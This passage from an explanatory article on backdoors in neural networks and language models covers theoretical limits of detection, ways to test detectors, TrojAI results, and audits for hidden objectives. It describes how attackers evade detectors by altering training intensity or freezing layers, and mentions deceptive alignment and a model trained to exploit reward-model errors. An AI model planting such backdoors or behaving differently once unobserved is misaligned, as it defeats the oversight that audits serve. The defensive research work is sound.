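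The method doesn't work directly for real-valued data, because $x^*-u$ may not be a valid input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each point individually looks like a typical input. They query the model at both points and extend a straight line through the two answers to estimate the value at $x^*$. They repeat this many times and take the median estimate. For polynomials of degree $k$, they use $k+1$ points and fit a curve.

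The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with labelled samples. Second, the true relationship between inputs and labels must have a known structure, such as being nearly linear. The defender must assume this structure and cannot always verify it. The attacker may choose the model and the input but not the true relationship. The proofs also assume a simple distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one.

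When these conditions hold, the defender's output is nearly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, which is what Goldwasser and colleagues mean by security. The output can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the attacker, because the defence is not guaranteed to recover the true label of every input. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise a defender with enough clean data could just discard the suspect model.

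| True relationship | What the defender gets | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear, with $n$ input variables | A safe answer for any chosen input | Errors can grow by a factor of about $20n$ |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree $k$ | A safe answer for any chosen input | Errors can grow by a factor of roughly $(nk^2)^k$, up to constants |
| Close to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees | A complete clean model | The suspect model must already be very accurate |

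With 100 input variables, a model must be within 0.0005 of the truth on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most 1 on every input. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method for linear relationships lowers the ratio between these two errors from about $n$ to $n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of variables, and also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer for any input up or down. The ratio grows much faster for polynomials. With 10 variables and degree 3, it would be 729,000 even without the constants.

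The third method can be faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of variables, it runs in polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues cite takes superpolynomial time.

In the game, the attacker chooses the original function and the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is random. In this setting, the attacker chooses the input to attack but not the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Either restriction on the attacker can be enough to make a defence possible. A defender also needs less access in this setting, since all the methods only query the model and never inspect its weights.

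### What the theorems leave open about present networks

The negative theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but the usual ones may still be detectable. A check that finds 99% of the backdoors in a benchmark would not contradict the theorems. The attackers in the theorems control the training or the delivered model. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power, and the 2022 paper suggests that this kind of poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

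The guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights originally covered only simple networks with random features. Alam and Saalmann, writing in April 2026, still described white-box undetectable backdoors as possible for "a limited class of models". Choudhary and colleagues report that Kalavasis and colleagues have used obfuscation to extend such results to arbitrary neural networks and language models, but current obfuscation methods are too slow to be practical. All of these guarantees concern how the difficulty of finding a backdoor grows with the size of the problem, so they don't establish how long it would take to find one in a particular network.

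The positive theorems are at least as far from current practice. Nobody knows a simple formula that relates photographs to their labels, or prompts to good replies, so the methods for linear and polynomial relationships do not apply. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow this kind of defence. Relearning requires a trigger drawn at random from ordinary inputs, and real attackers have no reason to choose their triggers that way.

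A random trigger is also a poor model of a system that uses its own reasoning to decide when to misbehave. The Alignment Research Center studied the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and then acts differently once it notices that training is over. A new model trained to imitate such a system might acquire the same tendency, so comparing their answers might reveal nothing. The Center suggests that records of how the model was trained could help, because a defender who had the attacker's key could easily find the obfuscated backdoor in the circuit theorem.

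Cryptography could also prevent some backdoors, without having to detect them. A company that trains a model could supply a proof that it followed an agreed procedure, which the customer could check without repeating the training. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant an undetectable backdoor. Producing the proof currently takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof would not protect against poisoned data, because a company can follow the agreed procedure exactly on examples that an attacker has altered.

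## How to test whether a check works on attacks it was not built for

The theorems about detecting and removing backdoors rest on assumptions that today's networks do not meet, so an auditor of these networks has to measure how general a check is. The auditor cannot tell from a label like "universal" or "attack-agnostic" how many backdoors of a new form the check would detect, because the label describes how its developers designed it.

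Three kinds of test can supply that number:

- In a held-out test, the tester tunes the check on some families of attack, such as patches and blends, and then runs it on a family that played no part in the tuning, such as warps.
- In an adaptive test, someone who knows how the check works tries to plant a backdoor that evades it.
- In a blind audit, the auditor does not know whether a model has a backdoor or what the backdoor does.

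A check can do well on one of these and badly on another. Random probing of the last layer detected 99% of a very mixed set of backdoors in image classifiers, but only 11% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had frozen that layer.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose that a check detects 98% of patches, 96% of blends and 95% of per-sample patterns. The tester held out warps, and the check detects 40% of those. The average is

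$$\frac{98 + 96 + 95 + 40}{4} \approx 82\%$$

An attacker who can choose the family will choose warps and face a detection rate of 40%. If $d_i$ is the detection rate for family $i$, this attacker faces $\min_i d_i$, whatever the average is. The average also depends on which families the tester included. Adding three more easy families, each with a detection rate of 96%, would raise the average to 88%, but the detection rate for warps would still be 40%.

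The lowest detection rate can mislead too. The attack family that produced it may need more poisoned data or more access than some attackers have. The rate may also be low by chance. If the check detected 8 of only 20 models with warps, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 19% to 64%. The tester should then train more models with warps to narrow that range.

The tester also has to fix the threshold before looking at the held-out family. Lowering it afterwards would catch more warps, but it would also flag more clean models, and the warps would no longer be held out. The family also has to differ enough from the attacks used to tune the check for the test to be informative. If the check was tuned on yellow squares, for example, blue squares barely differ from what it has already seen.

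### How researchers have tested defences

Abad and colleagues surveyed how 183 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading security and AI conferences, tested their defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. The survey's conclusion states that 73% used *only* the two easy data sets, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three data sets.

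Most papers tested between one and five attacks. The patch from *BadNets* and the blend attack were the most common, and none of the five most common attacks dates from after 2021. Most of the attacks used wrong labels and visible triggers. Few papers discussed how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

In the survey's count, about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. This contradicts the claim in its introduction that researchers almost never test against one. But the count doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break the defence.

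Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves. Parts of the paper give the number as 15, but its table of defences lists 16 names in 15 rows. The tests covered three image datasets, four types of network, five attacks and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, as well as clean data. The completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

| What changed | Defence | Better result | Worse result |
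|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | NAD, which retrains the model with guidance from a cleaned copy | CIFAR-100: accuracy of roughly 65 to 75% on convolutional networks, attack success about 25% | ImageNet-1K: accuracy 0.1% |
| Data set | Metasift, which picks out training examples that are probably clean | ImageNet-1K: accuracy about 71%, attack success at most 1.4% | CIFAR-100: accuracy 9 to 13%, attack success up to 68% |
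| Data set | PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training | MNIST: accuracy about 99%, attack success below 10% | ImageNet-1K: did not finish within ten hours |
| Network type | Trap and Replace, which lures the backdoor into one part of the network and replaces that part | DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100: attack success about 7% | Vision transformer on CIFAR-100: attack success about 51% |
| Amount of poison | Spectral Signatures, which removes training examples that look like outliers | 0.5% of CIFAR-100: attack success 41% | 20% of CIFAR-100: attack success 95% |

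Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the models trained on CIFAR-100. A researcher who had tested Metasift on only one of these data sets would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Attack success has to be read together with accuracy. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is what guessing would give with 1,000 classes, so it had destroyed the model along with any backdoor. Abad and colleagues also scored how much each defence's attack success rate varied across data sets. Two of the three most consistent defences were Trap and Replace, which left models with about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and I-BAU, which left them with about 2%. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU halved accuracy even when the model had no backdoor.

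Changing the trigger also affected the results, and simple triggers weren't always easier to stop. Incompatibility Clustering, which looks for groups of training examples that don't help one another, left a simple patch working 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. In a smaller test, three detectors (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN) found successful patch backdoors but missed Narcissus, a correct-label attack that uses per-sample triggers. A test therefore needs both easy and difficult attacks, because success against a difficult one doesn't guarantee success against an easy one.

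Abad and colleagues kept each defence's default settings and acknowledge that these results probably understate what some of the defences can do. But an auditor facing an unknown backdoor would have little basis for choosing better settings, so the defaults seem a fair choice.

A more serious problem is that some of the attacks were weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, the blended trigger worked only 37 to 51% of the time in the three undefended convolutional networks, so a rate of 40% after a defence might mean that the defence did nothing. Likewise, some of the rise from 41% to 95% for Spectral Signatures may come from a stronger attack rather than a weaker defence. For more than half of the defences, attack success also varied a lot across ten repeats of the same experiment, so small differences between defences mean little.

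### The same backdoor, trained more or less hard

An attacker may be able to evade a check without changing the trigger, the payload or the affected classes. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, show that detection depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on the poison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and they planted each one in three ways:

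| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Moderate training resembles the settings that benchmarks normally use.

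Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on these models. PICCOLO and DBS reconstruct triggers, and the third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On 140 models from the TrojAI programme, PICCOLO had detected 81% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 4% of the clean models. DBS had detected 69%, with false alarms on 17%, and the meta classifier had detected 69%, with false alarms on 0%.

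Three detectors, two data sets and three triggers gave 18 combinations. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, on hate speech, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Some backdoors were hard to detect even with moderate training, and PICCOLO found almost none of these in the film-review models.

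The reason differs between detectors. In trigger reconstruction, the loss is low when a candidate text makes the model output the target class. The search adjusts the text step by step in whichever direction lowers the loss. The detector flags the model if the final loss is low enough.

In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. Even a search that reached the conservative model's trigger would probably have rejected it. Yan and colleagues attribute the high loss to stopping training as soon as the attack worked. But moderate training used the same stopping rule, so the smaller steps and smaller share of poison in conservative training must also have contributed, perhaps because larger steps overshoot the 70% mark.

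After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs. The loss was therefore almost flat for a long way around the trigger, and the search had no slope to follow. The meta classifier failed on these models because aggressive training had moved their weights much further than in any of the examples it had learned from, which all used typical settings.

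An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the detector, but needs control over training to set the learning rate or the number of passes. Someone who can only add examples to the data can choose only the amount of poison. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models with a wider range of intensities, but it is unclear how well that would work because they did not report false alarms on clean models trained just as aggressively. They also tested only one model, and only on classification.

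### Letting an attacker respond

An adaptive test goes further by giving the attacker the check itself, including its threshold, to practise against. The tester should record how difficult and damaging evasion is, as well as whether it succeeds. Evading BAIT, the search for fixed payloads in language models, required altering 40% of the training data and damaged the model. Another check could be evaded by freezing a classifier's last layer, which had almost no downside for the attacker. A backdoor got past both checks, but an auditor has much more reason to rely on BAIT.

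In both cases, the developers attacked their own check. They know its weak points, but they have little reason to spend months on an attack that would make their own paper less impressive. It is more convincing when a separate team with its own budget fails to break the check, as in the exercise that Forethought proposes. If an attack succeeds and the developers repair the check, the testers need to attack it again, since the repair may block only that attack.

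### The TrojAI programme

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, and it became the largest test of detectors whose developers did not know which models had backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half with backdoors. The models classified images, processed text, played simple games or detected malware, among other tasks.

In each round, the teams received a training set of labelled models, and the evaluators withheld a test set and usually a further holdout set. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the evaluators ran on their own machines with no network connection before returning scores and logs. The teams could not inspect the test models by hand, so the scores measured only how well the program worked.

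For each model, a detector reported a probability $p$ that it had a backdoor. The early rounds used cross-entropy as the score:

$$-\big[y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and a lower score is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and a team had to score below about half of that to pass a round. Detectors that ranked the models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities scored poorly, so the programme later moved to ROC-AUC. For example, a detector that gives every backdoored model 0.51 and every clean model 0.49 has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 but a cross-entropy of 0.67.

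An auditor usually has a single suspect model and needs a threshold to classify it, but ROC-AUC doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on known attacks still works on new ones.

The evaluators also ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. This is the programme's nearest equivalent to a held-out test:

| Detectors built for | Results on the other two rounds |
|---|---|
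| Round 2 | The two best teams' detectors transferred slightly to Round 3, and poorly or slightly to Round 4 |
| Round 3 | One strong team's detectors transferred poorly to both; another team kept its good Round 2 performance but failed on Round 4 |
| Round 4 | One strong team's detectors transferred poorly to both; another team had some that did well on Round 2 and reasonably on Round 3 |

Some teams' detectors therefore became more general as they were exposed to more kinds of models. This is encouraging, but it suggests that the generality came from having examples of each kind, which an auditor won't have for a new attack.

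Detectors also overfitted within a round. One team's early Round 4 submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. A later version did worse on the training models but well enough on the test models to beat the round. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have overfitted to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

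Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work in one domain, such as images, often fail in another, such as language. This conclusion is a judgement about how much work the teams needed to adapt their methods. The evaluators could not test it by running image detectors on language models, because most detectors accepted only one kind of model.

Their analysis of what makes detection harder agrees with Yan and colleagues. Many detectors worked well across different network architectures and data sets but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the properties of the trigger. In other studies, a change of network type often defeated a check. The TrojAI teams had labelled examples from each round to learn from, which may explain the difference. The analysis also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible settings, using about 300 models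 in Round 4 out of some 900 million combinations.

A benchmark that admits only reliable backdoors can also hide a detector's weakness on unreliable ones. In one round with large language models, the evaluators admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time, so the official scores didn't show the detectors' mixed results on weak backdoors. The detectors did better on question-answering models, where the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, even though most of the weak triggers scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where the official models had to reach 0.75.

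Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, were large language models, and none had more than 9 billion parameters. The programme therefore provides much better evidence about image classifiers and small text models than about current chatbots. Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

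### Blind audits of language models

TrojAI hid which models had backdoors, but the teams knew roughly what to expect from the labelled examples. In a stricter test, the auditor gets a model and no examples. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

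Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and analysing the model's internal features. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective.

The exercise was small, and it tested people as well as methods. All four teams examined the same model, so their three successes don't give a detection rate. There was no clean model, so the false-alarm rate is also unknown. The one failure could have been due to the team's access, its skill or luck. The hidden objective had no trigger, so it could show up in any conversation. A backdoor with a secret password would give auditors far fewer chances to find it.

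Lamerton and Roger's 2026 audits for secret loyalties support the same conclusion about access. They also used only inputs and outputs, and they found nothing without a hint. *ToxScreen* is a less blind test because it gives the auditor the behaviour to look for.

### A protocol for testing a check

An auditor, or a developer who wants auditors to trust a check, could combine the three tests as follows:

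1. Write down which attack forms matter for the decision, what access the auditor will have and what result will count as a detection.
2. Train backdoored models from several families, and clean models with the same architectures and training settings. Measure how often each trigger works, and keep some weak backdoors in the set.
3. Tune the check on some of the families, freeze it along with its threshold, and run it once on the others. Then repeat the process with different families held out.
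4. Within each family, vary the amount of poison, the learning rate, the length of training and the number of affected classes.
5. Give the frozen check to a separate team with a fixed budget, and ask them to evade it with a backdoor that still works.
6. Mix clean and backdoored models under neutral names, and have someone who doesn't know the proportions carry out the whole audit, including any steps that rely on judgement.

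The third and fourth steps need many models. If a check catches all $n$ backdoors in a family, the true miss rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. This is 14% for 20 models, and getting it below 5% takes 59. The same formula applies to false alarms on clean models. Eight families with 59 models each would require 472 backdoored models, which is feasible for small image classifiers but more than twice the number of large language models that TrojAI trained in total. For large models, an auditor may have to accept wide margins of error and spend the budget on the families that matter most.

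### What an audit report should state

The report on a suspect model should include the results of these tests, so readers can see what the verdict covers. The entries below are for a hypothetical image classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact file, identified by its checksum |
| Access | Weights and 5,000 clean images; no training data |
| Assumptions | At most a few target classes; the trigger changes the last layer |
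| Detection by family | Patches 39 of 40, blends 38 of 40, warps (held out) 16 of 40 |
| False alarms | 2 of 60 clean models with the same architecture |
| Adaptive test | An outside team with full details evaded the check after two weeks and needed control over training |
| Not tested | Backdoors confined to one source class; edited weights |
| Finding | No sign of a patch or blended trigger; weak evidence against a warp |

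The finding lists the forms of backdoor it covers because readers could take "no backdoor found" to mean every form. The checksum identifies the exact model file that was tested. If anyone fine-tunes the model or replaces the file, the finding no longer applies and the auditor has to run the check again.
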